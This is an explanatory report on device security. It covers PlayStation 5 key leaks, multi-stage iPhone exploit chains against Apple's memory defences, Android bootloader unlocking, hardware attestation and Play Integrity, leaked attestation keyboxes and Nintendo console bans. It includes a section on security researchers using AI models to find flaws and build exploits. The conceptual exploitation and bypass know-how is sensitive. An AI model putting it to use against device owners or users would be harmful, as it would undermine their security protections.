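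Much of the confusion came from reports that the console uses these keys to check whether its bootloader is genuine. That description could fit several kinds of key, and the consequences of a leak would be very different for each.

| Type of key | Would the console contain it? | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Yes | Read the encrypted start-up software |
| Public key | Yes | Check Sony's signatures, which is harmless |
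| Signing key | No, unless Sony made a gross error | Approve any software |
| One secret key for both decryption and approval, as on the original Xbox | Yes | Read the software and approve replacements |

The leaked keys are almost certainly decryption keys, or values from which the console derives them. Tom's Hardware reports they are burned into the console's main chip, where Sony would have no reason to put a signing key. Sony could in principle have used the original Xbox's arrangement, but it had already moved to public-key signatures with the PlayStation 3. Even HotHardware's alarming report describes keys that decrypt the bootloader and does not explain how someone could use them to approve a new one.

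People who work on PlayStation 5 exploits called the leaked values "keyseeds". One of them complained that the press was exaggerating, because an attacker would also need secrets from the console's fuses or a flaw in the boot ROM. The technology magazine PCQuest distinguished between reading the software and signing it, and said that signing depended on exactly which keys had leaked. Well-known console hackers said the leak was genuine, but Sony had not commented when Taylor-Hill reported on it for the news site Insider Gaming.

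Several reports called the leak unpatchable, which is true in a limited sense. Sony cannot change the keys in chips it has already sold, so it cannot stop people from decrypting the start-up software they already have. But the company's signing key is still secret as far as anyone knows, and the consoles still check signatures.

Being able to read the software can still lead to a jailbreak, as it did on the Wii. Sony could probably fix a bootloader flaw with an update, but not a boot ROM flaw.

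In an earlier leak of this kind, fail0verflow announced in November 2021 that it had the PlayStation 5's encryption "root keys". Orland's *Hacking group says it has found encryption keys* called this an important first step towards unlocking the console. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, recalled a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack on how hard it is to give people devices that contain secrets they are not supposed to learn.

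As of late 2026, nobody appears to have released altered PlayStation 5 firmware based on the leaked keys. A jailbreak called Relapse did come out at the end of September, and it works on system versions 7.00 to 13.60 (Connor, 2026, *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked*). TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that it does not work on version 14.00, which Sony had released about two weeks before the jailbreak.

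That limit suggests Relapse uses a flaw in software that Sony can update. Someone with the signing key could have approved altered software for any version. On 20 October, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported on a video that seemed to show a kernel exploit on the newest version too. Nearly ten months after the leak, hackers were still looking for flaws in the software that runs once the PlayStation 5 has started normally.

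## Taking control after a correct boot

A phone can pass every start-up check and come under an attacker's control a few minutes later. Verified boot checks a program when the phone loads it, but the program then reads web pages, messages and documents from strangers, which no maker could sign in advance. If the program has a flaw, a malformed file can make it do things its developers never intended. The program's signature stays valid because the signed program file has not changed.

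In August 2010, iPhone owners could jailbreak their phones just by visiting a website called JailbreakMe. *Apple Patches iPhone Jailbreak Security Vulnerabilities* (Prince, 2010) reports that one of the two flaws JailbreakMe used was in code for drawing fonts. A doctored font overflowed the memory set aside for it, much as the oversized USB answer did on the Nintendo Switch. Apple fixed both flaws about a week later. The next version of JailbreakMe used a flaw in how iPhones display PDF files, which Apple fixed in July 2011. *Apple Releases iOS 4.3.4 to Address Latest Jailbreaking Vulnerability* (MacRumors, 2011) reports that this flaw could also have let malicious downloads infect people's devices.

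### From a web page to the kernel

Attackers today usually need more than two flaws. *The History of iOS Exploits*, by Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, analyzes two attack kits that became public in 2026: Coruna, which works on iOS 13 to 17, and DarkSword, for iOS 18. Both start in the Safari browser and go through several stages.

The first stage exploits a flaw in the part of Safari that displays web pages. The flaw lets a hostile page read and change the browser's memory and, with further work, make the browser run instructions the attacker has chosen. But the attacker is still confined by the sandbox, which keeps each app away from other apps' data and from most of the system.

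To escape, the attacker exploits a second program that accepts requests from Safari and has fewer restrictions. From there the attacker can reach parts of the kernel that Safari cannot. A flaw in one of those parts lets the attacker read and write the kernel's memory.

The kernel's memory holds the records that determine what each program may do, such as which user it runs as and whether a sandbox applies to it. The last stage of a jailbreak is to edit these records so that the owner's programs run with full control and without Apple's signature. Spies can often stop before this stage. DarkSword's developers, for example, needed only the ability to read and write kernel memory to get what they wanted from a phone. Coruna also defeated two further protections, which let it load unsigned programs and give them any permissions.

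Owners have an advantage over remote attackers because they can install an app that runs their code. The app starts inside its own sandbox, so they don't need a browser flaw to get that far.

Every stage has to work, so the maker can break the chain by fixing one flaw. Suppose an attack needs four flaws and each update has a 10% chance of fixing any given one. The attack survives one update with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and six updates with probability 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Real updates are less random, since Apple fixes the flaws it knows about first.

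### Surviving a restart

A restart undoes any attack that exists only in working memory. According to ElcomSoft, Apple's iOS 26.2 update included a forced restart that removed memory-only spyware.

An attacker who wants a jailbreak to survive a reboot cannot alter the system files, because the kernel checks them against a hash that Apple has signed. The owner's data has no such protection, so an untethered jailbreak can leave a malformed file there, where one of Apple's own programs will open it during or soon after start-up. At the next start, the boot ROM, iBoot and the kernel all pass their checks. The approved program then opens the file, which triggers a flaw in the program and restarts the attack.

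This requires at least one extra flaw, in a program that reads the file automatically. It also requires an attack that works nearly every time, since a failure during start-up could leave the phone restarting endlessly. Most jailbreak developers have settled for jailbreaks that the owner must reactivate after each restart. With Dopamine, for example, the owner opens an app on the phone and runs the exploit again, which is less work than connecting a computer.

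### Apple's defences in memory

Verified boot guarantees that the kernel is genuine when it starts. Since 2016 Apple has added defences meant to prevent changes to the kernel while the phone is running.

| Defence | First iPhone chip | What it blocks | How attackers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked kernel code (2016) | A10 | Rewriting the kernel's instructions | Changed the kernel's data instead |
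| Pointer authentication (2018) | A12 | Redirecting the processor by overwriting an address | Found bypasses, or avoided redirecting it |
| Page Protection Layer (2018) | A12 | Using a compromised kernel to approve new code | Found bypasses, or changed unprotected data |
| Secure Page Table Monitor (2023) | A15 | The same, with stronger separation from the kernel | Took the data they wanted without attacking it |
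| Memory Integrity Enforcement (2025) | A19 | Most memory overflows and uses of freed memory | Looked for the few flaws that survive it |

The first of these blocked the most direct method, used by early jailbreaks, of exploiting a kernel flaw to overwrite the instructions that check signatures. On an A10 or later chip, iBoot places the kernel in a reserved region of memory, and the hardware then blocks all changes to that region until the next restart. Apple protects the software of the phone's smaller processors in a similar way.

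Attackers could still overwrite stored addresses to run the kernel's genuine instructions in an order that suited them. Pointer authentication, the defence that complicated usbliter8 on the A13, made this much harder. But modern processors start work on instructions before it is certain that those instructions will be needed, and in Apple's first version of pointer authentication, the timing of this work could reveal the secret code that protects an address, according to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*.

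The kernel also normally edits page tables, which record what memory each program can use and whether the program can change it or run it as code. To protect these tables, Apple moved the job of editing them to the Page Protection Layer and later to the Secure Page Table Monitor, which the rest of the kernel cannot overrule.

All of this pushed attackers from the kernel's code towards its data, which a kernel has to be able to change in order to work. In iOS 15, Apple made some of that data unchangeable too, but could not do so for all of it.

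### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's newest defence, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, is designed to stop attackers from corrupting memory in the first place. It has two main parts.

The first is software that hands out memory and keeps different types of data in separate areas, so an attacker who misuses a block meant for one type has trouble reaching data of another type. But an area on an iPhone is at least 16 KB and can hold many small blocks of the same type, and this method does not separate those blocks from each other.

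The processor gives each of those blocks a tag, which is a secret 4-bit number, and puts the same tag in the address that a program uses to reach the block. Whenever the program reads or writes the block, the processor compares the two tags and stops the program immediately if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so data that overflows from one into the next causes a mismatch. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory. This catches use-after-free flaws, the type behind checkm8, because the old address still has the old tag.

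A four-bit tag has only 16 possible values, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16. A wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a log entry. The tags would be poor protection if attackers could keep guessing unnoticed. An attack that needs two independent guesses to be right succeeds only about once in 256 attempts. Apple put much of its effort into preventing attackers from learning the tags in some other way.

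The defence does not catch every mistake. For example, it misses an overflow that stays inside a single block, because the whole block has the same tag. Tags also do not help when the kernel uses correct addresses but applies the wrong rule.

Apple had its own attackers work on the design from 2020 to 2025. They tried to adapt attacks that spyware companies had used on iPhones, and could not get any of them working again, even after swapping in new flaws. Apple was testing its own product, but ElcomSoft's experience supports the result. ElcomSoft sells an app that breaks into iPhones to copy their data for investigators, so it had a strong commercial reason to make its exploit work. On iOS 26.0 and 26.0.1 the exploit works on older phones, but an iPhone 17 with the same software shuts the app down as soon as the exploit starts.

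### Why public jailbreaks became rare

Jailbreaks for the latest iOS version were once routine. As late as February 2021, the tool unc0ver could jailbreak every iPhone running iOS 11.0 to 14.3, including the newest models, according to Sophos' *Remember the last big jailbreak news?* (2021). A month earlier, Apple had released iOS 14.4, which fixed the flaw unc0ver used.

Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, who work for the phone security company iVerify, give several reasons for the decline. An attack now needs so many flaws and tricks that one person can seldom find them all. Someone who does can sell them to Apple or a spyware maker, sometimes for millions of dollars. Apple and spyware makers have also hired many of the hobbyists. And releasing a jailbreak to the public gives Apple a working copy of the attack to study and block.

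By their account, Linus Henze was the last person to find a complete set of flaws alone and publish it, and he presented it at a Mac security conference in 2022. Later jailbreaks have mostly reused flaws that were exposed because spies were using them. Dopamine's support for versions up to iOS 16.6 relies on flaws from a spying campaign called Operation Triangulation, and its support up to iOS 17.2.1 relies on flaws from Coruna. In both cases Apple had fixed the flaws before hobbyists turned them into a jailbreak.

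Dopamine 3.0, released in early August 2026 by Lars Fröder, was the first public jailbreak for iOS 26. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* reports that on iOS 26 it works only on versions 26.0 and 26.0.1, and only on devices with an A12 or A13 chip. On A14 to A17 chips it supports nothing later than iOS 17.3.1, and it does not support the A18 or A19 at all. The A13 iPhones that can run iOS 26 are the iPhone 11 series and the 2020 iPhone SE. usbliter8 also affects these phones, but Dopamine doesn't need that flaw.

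An owner therefore needed a phone that was about six years old and had not been updated for most of a year. Dopamine leaves the signed system files unchanged, because altering them would make the phone's checks fail, and stores its own files elsewhere.

The 326-day delay is better evidence of which exploits hobbyists could obtain than of how long iOS 26 was secure. People with private exploits have little reason to announce them, so the public record tends to overstate how long a system stayed secure.

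### PlayStation kernels and Sony's hypervisor

Public kernel exploits have stayed much more common on Sony's consoles. The PlayStation 4 and 5 both run systems based on FreeBSD, an operating system whose code anyone can read, so hackers can look for known FreeBSD mistakes that Sony has not fixed. In 2024 the security researcher Andy Nguyen released PPPwn, which takes over a PlayStation 4 through its network port. The flaw it uses had been public since 2006 and is in the kernel itself, so an attacker can skip the browser and sandbox stages. PPPwn allows a tethered jailbreak on system versions up to 11.00. Sony fixed the flaw in a later version.

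The PlayStation 4 has no hypervisor, so an attacker who controls the kernel can do nearly anything. Sony added a hypervisor to the PlayStation 5 that prevents even the kernel from reading or changing its own code. This limits attackers to the kernel's data, much as Apple's defences do.

In October 2024 a hacker known as SpecterDev presented a way to bypass the hypervisor in system versions 1 and 2. Sony had built in debugging settings that could relax the protection, and the kernel could change them. The hypervisor reread those settings whenever the console woke from rest mode. An attacker who controlled the kernel could switch the settings on, put the console to sleep and wake it unprotected. Sony changed the design in later versions.

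Kernel exploits have reached much newer versions, up to 13.60 with Relapse and possibly the newest version, if the October video is genuine. Hobbyists have run unofficial programs and copied games on later versions without breaking the hypervisor, by changing only the kernel's data.

Money probably explains part of the contrast with the iPhone. When Sony opened its reward program for PlayStation flaws to the public in 2020, it offered $50,000 or more for the most serious ones on the PlayStation 4. A complete iPhone attack can sell for many times that, and governments have little interest in breaking into consoles, so a hacker gives up less by publishing a console flaw.

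### Five days with Mythos Preview

iPhone jailbreaks were scarce partly because few people had the skill to make them, and AI has begun to change that. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argue that earlier language models could find ordinary programming mistakes but could not turn them into iPhone exploits, because the people who knew how kept their methods private and the models had no examples to learn from. The leaks of 2026 supplied some examples. In April the security company Calif described using Anthropic's model Claude to take apart an exploit for the iPhone's Safari browser and adapt it to a Mac. Claude also wrote its own variant, according to Calif's list of its research (2026).

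The next target was Memory Integrity Enforcement, which protects Macs with Apple's M5 chip as well as recent iPhones. Bruce Dang of Calif found two suitable flaws on 25 April with the help of Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model. Dion Blazakis joined Calif two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools they needed. By 1 May they had a working exploit, the first public one to corrupt kernel memory on a Mac with this protection. It gives an ordinary user full administrative control.

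Both flaws appear when a Mac connects to a hostile file server. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* explains that one makes the kernel leak leftover contents of its memory. The other makes the kernel treat one kind of data as another, because it relies on the server's label for a reply instead of keeping track of what it requested. The exploit then changes only data. The hardware would have prevented changes to the kernel's code.

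According to Calif, Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, and it helped throughout the rest of the work. Getting around a new defence was harder for the model to do alone, and the company says human expertise made the difference there. Because the people involved were experts, the exploit is better evidence of how much AI speeds up experts than of what a beginner could do with the same model.

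The attack wasn't a jailbreak either, because Mac owners can already have administrative control of their own computers and it did not have to break out of an iPhone app's sandbox. But it took less than a week to get past a defence that Apple had spent five years developing.

### A PDF that jailbreaks the newest iPhone

Calif later jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro live on stage at the Hexacon security conference in Paris on 16 October. The phone was running iOS 27.0.1, then the latest public version. The team restarted the phone and unlocked it with the normal passcode, and the jailbreak came back by itself with full administrative access, according to AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026).

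The attack arrives as a PDF sent through iMessage or Signal, and the user only has to open it. *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, on the German site MacTechNews, calls it the first jailbreak since iOS 9 to survive a restart. Fugu14, which Henze published in 2021 for versions of iOS 14 that were already out of date, also survived a restart. Still, the public had not seen an untethered jailbreak of the current iOS version on the newest hardware for about a decade.

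A week later Apple began selling its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo. MacRumors' *iPhone Duo Jailbroken on Launch Day* (2026) reported that Calif had jailbroken one within hours. The Duo's iOS 27.1 had the same flaws, and the attack needed hardly any changes.

On 3 November Calif posted a video of its jailbreak on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode switched on. This optional setting, meant for people such as journalists and politicians who may be targets of spyware, turns off many features that attackers have used. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reported that the jailbreak survived an update to iOS 27.2. In the video, the victim accepts a PDF through AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and Calif's animation soon appears. The team then installs the update, and the animation is back by the time the phone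 asks for its passcode.

*Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) relays what Stefan Esser of Calif told the German publisher Heise. In Lockdown Mode, a PDF received this way opens in Apple's Preview app. Memory Integrity Enforcement protects Preview only when Lockdown Mode is on, so Lockdown Mode did add an obstacle, but the team found a way around it. The jailbreak outlasted the update because it depends on a flaw in a part of the system that iOS 27.2 does not change. The phone correctly started Apple's genuine update, then read the attackers' stored data as before.

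The attack in the video began on a version older than 27.2, and MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) describes only the jailbreak persisting through the update. Nobody outside Calif appears to know whether a phone already running 27.2 can be infected. The attack also requires the victim to accept the file, and by default iPhones receive AirDrop files only from the owner's contacts.

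Apple had said in March that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a phone in Lockdown Mode. Calif's demonstration does not contradict this, since it was not a real spyware attack. Esser called such statements mostly marketing, and said Lockdown Mode can turn an attack that needs no action from the victim into one that needs a tap, but cannot rule attacks out.

### What Calif has released

| Date in 2026 | Target | What Calif has shown | State of the flaws |
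|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | M5 Mac, macOS 26.4.1 | Video, then details of both flaws in July | Fixed in macOS 26.6 |
| 16 October | iPhone 18 Pro, iOS 27.0.1 | Live demonstration and videos | Mostly fixed in iOS 27.2 |
| 23 October | iPhone Duo, iOS 27.1 | Video | Mostly fixed in iOS 27.2 |
| 3 November | iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode | Video | The flaw behind its persistence was unfixed on 12 November |

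None of these gave iPhone owners a jailbreak they could use. On the day of the conference, Calif's *iPhone* (2026) promised that "everything will be released in due time", which some readers may have taken as a promise of a tool. Esser told Heise that the company had no plans to release one for end users, though it might publish a proof of concept. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) notes that, as of 8 November, Calif had given no technical details of the Lockdown Mode attack and Apple had not responded, so outsiders cannot yet check how reliable the attack is. The live restart on stage is better evidence than an edited video, and Calif's later claims are easier to believe because Apple confirmed the flaws behind its Mac exploit by fixing them.

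The iPhone work again combined experienced people with AI, although the reports don't separate their contributions as Calif did for the Mac. According to Rechsteiner, the team said in a talk that it had access to an unreleased cybersecurity model in OpenAI's Astra series. With this model, it could supposedly take just a few hours to build attacks that need at most one tap. Calif also lists an August write-up on two ways to take over a Mac across a network without a password, both developed in four hours.

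### Flaws that an update can close

Unlike the boot ROM flaws in older iPhones, all of these mistakes are in software that the maker can replace, so a fix can reach hundreds of millions of phones without anyone changing a chip. iOS 27 alone fixed 126 security flaws, 20 of them in the kernel (Ofonagoro, 2026, *iOS 27 Fixes 126 Security Flaws, Including 20 Kernel Issues*). Apple also fixed most of the flaws in the October jailbreak before the end of that month, in an update that iTnews covered in *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*.

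An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the maker. Calif reported 38 flaws to Apple between March and late July. In its notes for iOS 27, Apple credits Calif, together with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, for two flaws that could crash a phone, though nothing links them to the jailbreaks. A maker with a good model can search its code before release, which outsiders cannot do.

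Attackers can work faster than Apple, however. Calif needed about five days to turn the Mac flaws into an exploit, and nearly three months passed between the finished exploit and the announcement that a fix was available. Apple has to find everything a fix might break, test the fix and persuade people to install it. To shorten the wait, it now sends out some urgent fixes, such as those for Safari, separately from full system updates.

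Attackers can also study each fix to find the flaw it repairs. In March, Calif compared one of these small updates with the software it replaced and worked out what Apple had repaired without announcing it. In April, Calif had AI analyse an already fixed kernel flaw with no human guidance, a job that used to require a specialist. Such analysis makes it easier to attack people who forget to update. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki estimate that a quarter of devices were not running iOS 26 seven months after its release.

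Updates do protect the people who install them. On 4 November the security firm Sekoia described a campaign that planted attacks on websites its victims were likely to visit, with a different exploit for each type of phone. Every flaw the campaign used already had a fix, and phones with the latest software were safe from these attacks.

Apple may also be getting better at noticing attacks that its other defences miss. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, whose company sells such detection, complain that iPhones have never let security apps watch the system for signs of a break-in. In September, Calif found Endpoint Security, the framework that lets Mac security software do this, in a test version of iOS 27.2. Such monitoring could warn a journalist whose phone has opened a malicious PDF, but an owner jailbreaking their own phone can choose not to install the security app.

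## Permitted unlocking, remote checks and bans

The makers of many Android phones let owners switch off verified boot and run other software without an exploit. Once an owner does this, the maker no longer controls what the phone runs, so a bank or game company that cares has to check each phone remotely.

### Locked and unlocked phones

An Android bootloader checks whether it is locked or unlocked before it loads anything else. A locked bootloader starts only software with a trusted signature, while an unlocked one shows a warning and then starts whatever software is installed, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*.

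To unlock a phone, the owner connects it to a computer and sends a command. Someone must confirm the choice on the phone, so malware alone cannot unlock it. The confirmation screen starts with "do not unlock" selected, and the command fails if nobody responds within 30 seconds. If the owner confirms, the phone erases all personal data. Android's compatibility rules, in *Device Integrity*, require phones to keep the record of their lock state in tamper-evident storage, like the rollback index.

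| Bootloader | Installed system | What the owner sees at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Signed by the maker | No warning |
| Locked | Signed with a key the owner chose | Yellow screen: the phone is loading a different operating system |
| Unlocked | Anything | Orange screen: the software may not be intact, so store no sensitive data |
| Locked | Nothing with a valid signature | Red screen, and the phone does not start |

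The yellow and orange warning screens appear each time the phone starts and disappear after ten seconds. If a dishonest repair shop unlocked a phone to install altered software, the owner would therefore get it back with its data erased and a warning at every start.

Locking the phone again erases the data a second time. Android's designers had in mind someone buying a used phone from a programmer. If the phone is locked and shows no warning, the buyer can be confident that it runs the manufacturer's software. The erasure also removes malformed files like those that untethered jailbreaks leave in the owner's data.

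### Locking again with the owner's key

An unlocked phone has no effective start-up protection. This suits a programmer testing software, but not someone who wants to run a different system and still be protected from intruders and thieves. Google's Pixel phones therefore also accept a public key that the owner chooses. The owner unlocks the phone, installs the new system and its key, and locks the phone again. The bootloader then accepts systems signed with either Google's key or the owner's.

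Only the end user may set this key, never the factory or a seller. On the Pixel 2, the key is stored in an area that can be changed only while the phone is unlocked, so nobody can replace it without erasing the owner's data. The yellow screen shows the first eight digits of the key's hash, which the owner can compare with the digits the system's developers publish.

GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, works this way. Its developers sign it with their own key, and a Pixel running it blocks altered software just as it would with Google's system. This is close to what Schoen wanted in 2003, because the phone resists intruders while its owner makes the final decision about whom to trust. The owner's control also means that the maker cannot use this arrangement to freeze the phone's software.

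### Makers that have withdrawn the option

Android's rules do not require phone makers to offer unlocking, and several have cut back on it. Samsung's US phones already lacked the unlock setting. Android Authority's *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (July 2025) reported that One UI 8, a new version of Samsung's system software, seemed to remove it everywhere else. The site confirmed that its own non-US Galaxy Z Fold 7 lacked the setting, but Samsung had not yet commented.

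The change also affects phones bought when unlocking was still possible, if their owners install the update. According to OSnews, the new bootloader no longer contains the code for unlocking, so making the setting visible again would not help. Owners who want to keep the option to unlock have to stay on older software and go without later security fixes.

Xiaomi has instead limited how many devices each user can unlock per year. It once set no limit, then allowed three, and by January 2025 allowed one, according to Android Authority's *Yet another company makes flashing custom ROMs more restrictive* (2025). Masiero found in February 2026 that owners could still apply through Xiaomi's community app, though new accounts had to wait 30 days first (*Unlocking bootloader*, 2026).

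OnePlus tightened its conditions for unlocking the bootloader on 24 July 2026 for phones with ColorOS 16 or later. Applicants need an account at least 60 days old, must verify their real name with a face scan, and can unlock at most four devices a year, according to IT之家's *一加调整深度测试 Bootloader 解锁申请条件* (2026). Limits like these hinder a shop that wants to alter phones in bulk but hardly affect someone with one phone. The face scan also lets OnePlus identify who unlocked each phone.

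Google still lets owners unlock Pixels, but GrapheneOS expects it to stop, according to *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it* (Simons, 2026). The project also alleges that Google has been asking phone makers whether they work with GrapheneOS and threatening them over their licences for Google's apps. Simons mentions no published proof, and Google had not responded when the article appeared on 20 November. GrapheneOS will soon depend less on Google's phones, since Motorola plans to offer its Signature 27 with the system.

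### How a server checks a phone

A company cannot see the warning screen on a customer's phone, and an app on a rooted phone cannot trust what the system tells it. Remote attestation gets around this by having separate hardware inside the phone vouch for how the phone started. Some chips for AI servers can produce similar reports. On Android, the process has five steps:

1. The phone's maker installs a secret attestation key in secure hardware, which Android itself cannot read. Google (2019) supplied these keys and required them on phones sold with Android 8 or later. Certificates link each key to a root key that Google controls.
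2. When the phone starts, the bootloader tells the secure hardware whether it is locked and what it has loaded. This happens before Android runs, so a rooted system cannot change the record afterward.
3. When the owner opens an app, the company's server sends a random number, called a challenge.
4. The secure hardware puts the challenge and the start-up record into a report and signs it.
5. The app passes the report to the server, which checks the signature and applies the company's policy.

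The signature on the report amounts to

*A* = Sign(attestation key, *H*(*c*, *L*, *B*, *K*))

where *c* is the challenge, *L* is whether the bootloader is locked, *B* is the result of verified boot, and *K* identifies the public key that approved the operating system. The challenge prevents replays, like the random number in Apple's installation approvals. On some phones since Android 10, the report also contains a hash that covers all the system's partitions, so a server can match it to a specific published release, as Mayrhofer and colleagues explain.

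The server must check that the certificates lead back to Google's root key and that Google has not revoked any of them. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to run these checks on the phone, because a compromised system could then approve itself.

The owner of an unlocked phone can intercept the report but cannot change *L* from "unlocked" to "locked" without invalidating the signature. However, the report describes only the start-up. If an attacker takes over the kernel an hour later with a malicious PDF, the secure hardware will still report, correctly, that the phone started with approved software.

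### Play Integrity

Any developer can use these reports directly, but most rely on Google to interpret them. Google's Play Integrity service collects the evidence from the phone and returns a verdict to the app's developer. The verdict also covers whether the app is genuine and came from Google's store.

The service replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down fully in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). SafetyNet originally looked for signs of rooting from inside Android. *Vronicle* (2021), a paper about proving where videos come from, notes that this let people get around it. Someone with full control of the system could hide the signs or falsify the answers.

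Google then moved step by step to evidence from secure hardware. In December 2024, it announced that every verdict on phones with Android 13 or later would require this evidence (Google, 2024), and the change became automatic for all apps in May 2025. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels of verdict, which the table applies to four phones with working attestation.

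| Phone with Android 13 or later | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's system, updated within the past year | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Maker's system, last updated two years ago | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GrapheneOS, locked with its developers' key | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unlocked and rooted | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The basic level shows little more than that the check ran on a physical Android device. Google does not guarantee that the app itself is running on that device, which could be relaying answers for a simulated phone elsewhere. The device level requires a locked bootloader and a Google-certified system. The strong level also requires a recent security update.

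Google expected the 2025 change to reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%. It expected device verdicts to fall by only about 0.4%, because most newer phones already supplied hardware evidence. The new update rule therefore affected many more people than the measures against false reports.

Each developer chooses how to respond to Play Integrity's results, and Google suggests some options milder than blocking, such as asking for extra proof of identity or matching less trusted phones against each other in online games. Some developers are stricter. According to Bennett (2025), for example, Microsoft planned to enforce the new strong level by 30 September 2025 in Intune, which companies use to manage employees' phones.

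Google reports that apps using Play Integrity see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This comparison probably overstates the service's effect, because developers who adopt it are likely to take other precautions.

### Leaked attestation keys

If an attestation key leaks, someone can use a copy to sign a report that describes a rooted phone as locked and intact.

Some phone makers have let attestation keys leak. Many phones received their keys in a file called a keybox, which the maker normally encrypts so that only one phone's secure hardware can open it. But test versions of the software can accept an unencrypted keybox, and some makers or suppliers used these outside testing, according to *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, a company that makes attestation software. Google forbids unencrypted keyboxes on phones for sale but relies partly on makers' assurances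 that they comply.

When a key leaks, Google revokes it by adding its certificate to a published list, and servers that check the list reject reports signed with that key. Google finds leaked keys on social media, through researchers, and by noticing unusual patterns in the reports that servers receive. It usually revokes them within several days of finding them. People also sell keyboxes, and A-SIT Plus relays community reports that these commonly stop working within days or a couple of weeks. Some sellers claim their keys last for years, but A-SIT Plus advises readers to doubt this.

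Revocation also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Google had makers install the same key in a whole batch of phones, because a key unique to one phone would let every app identify that phone. When one copy leaks, revoking the key makes every phone in the batch fail the check. Google therefore considers how many phones would be affected when deciding how fast to revoke a leaked key, which keeps working until then.

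A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys matter less for security than they might seem to. A criminal trying to defraud thousands of bank customers would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys, and tricking the customers with fake messages would be cheaper. The keys are more useful to hobbyists who want to run a banking app on their own rooted phones.

Google's longer-term remedy is to stop putting secret keys into phones from outside. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes a replacement in which each phone generates its own secret key inside the secure hardware, and the factory records only the matching public key. When the phone goes online, it proves to Google's servers that it is one of the recorded phones and receives certificates for new attestation keys. These certificates last up to about two months, after which the phone has to request new ones.

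This removes the factory file that could leak and lets Google cut off one phone without affecting the rest of its batch. Google can also refuse new certificates to phones running software with a known serious flaw until their owners update it. To protect privacy, each app gets a different key, and the Google server that recognises the phone has no access to the keys it is certifying.

Google planned to make the system compulsory with Android 13, but some newer phones still used factory keys. Phones that launch with Android 16 can no longer use them. Older phones will keep their factory keys for as long as the phones last, so companies must either accept some risk of false reports or turn away customers with older phones.

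The two-month limit works much like an expiry date on software approvals, which phone makers have never set. A phone that misses a renewal still starts and makes calls, but it can no longer prove its condition to a server. This makes expiry tolerable for customers but limits what it can enforce.

### Secure systems that fail the check

GrapheneOS keeps verified boot on but gets the same Play Integrity result as a rooted phone. It fails the device level because Google has not certified it, and certification covers more than security. A certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and comes with Google's own anti-malware features. It passes the device level even if its software is two years old.

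This affects people who pay with their phones. In late November 2026, GrapheneOS complained that Google's checks shut its users out of Google Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*). Users in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America have other apps for contactless payment, but North Americans, about 35% of users, have few. In August, the project accused the finance company Revolut of locking out GrapheneOS users while still supporting Android 9, released in 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*).

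GrapheneOS wants companies to keep using attestation. In its guide for app developers, it asks them to read the hardware's report directly and add the GrapheneOS signing keys to the ones they accept. The value *K* in the report makes this possible. A bank could then admit a locked phone running GrapheneOS and still reject a rooted one.

Users reported that since mid-October the app of the Dutch bank ASN had sometimes refused payments on GrapheneOS through the European payment service Wero, while still showing them their accounts. In a letter that a user posted, Wero's operator argued that hardware attestation can prove where a key came from, but not that the app and operating system are intact (anoni.net community, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查*, 2026).

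That argument is weak, at least for the operating system, because Android's reports do include the result of verified boot. A better reason is that accepting other systems takes more work. A company has to decide which developers to trust, keep track of their keys and answer for it if one turns out to be careless. With Play Integrity, it can leave all of that to Google. But Google also sells a competing system, and GrapheneOS considers the arrangement illegal under competition law.

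### Banning a console from the network

Console makers use their servers in a similar way, but usually to punish owners for past actions. In June 2025, soon after the Switch 2 went on sale, Nintendo began banning consoles that had used the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copies of many games for the original Switch. Some users had loaded it with copies of games they owned, and others with pirated games. A perfect copy of a game carries the same valid signature as the original, so a signature check alone cannot distinguish the two.

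Nintendo describes the ban as permanent. It blocks online play, Nintendo's shop, game updates, and game-key cards, which are cartridges that require a download because they don't contain the full game. The ban applies to the console, so switching accounts doesn't get around it, and BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* reports that a factory reset doesn't help either. People who bought used consoles found that the consoles had been banned under previous owners. According to Notebookcheck, one of these buyers got the console from Walmart.

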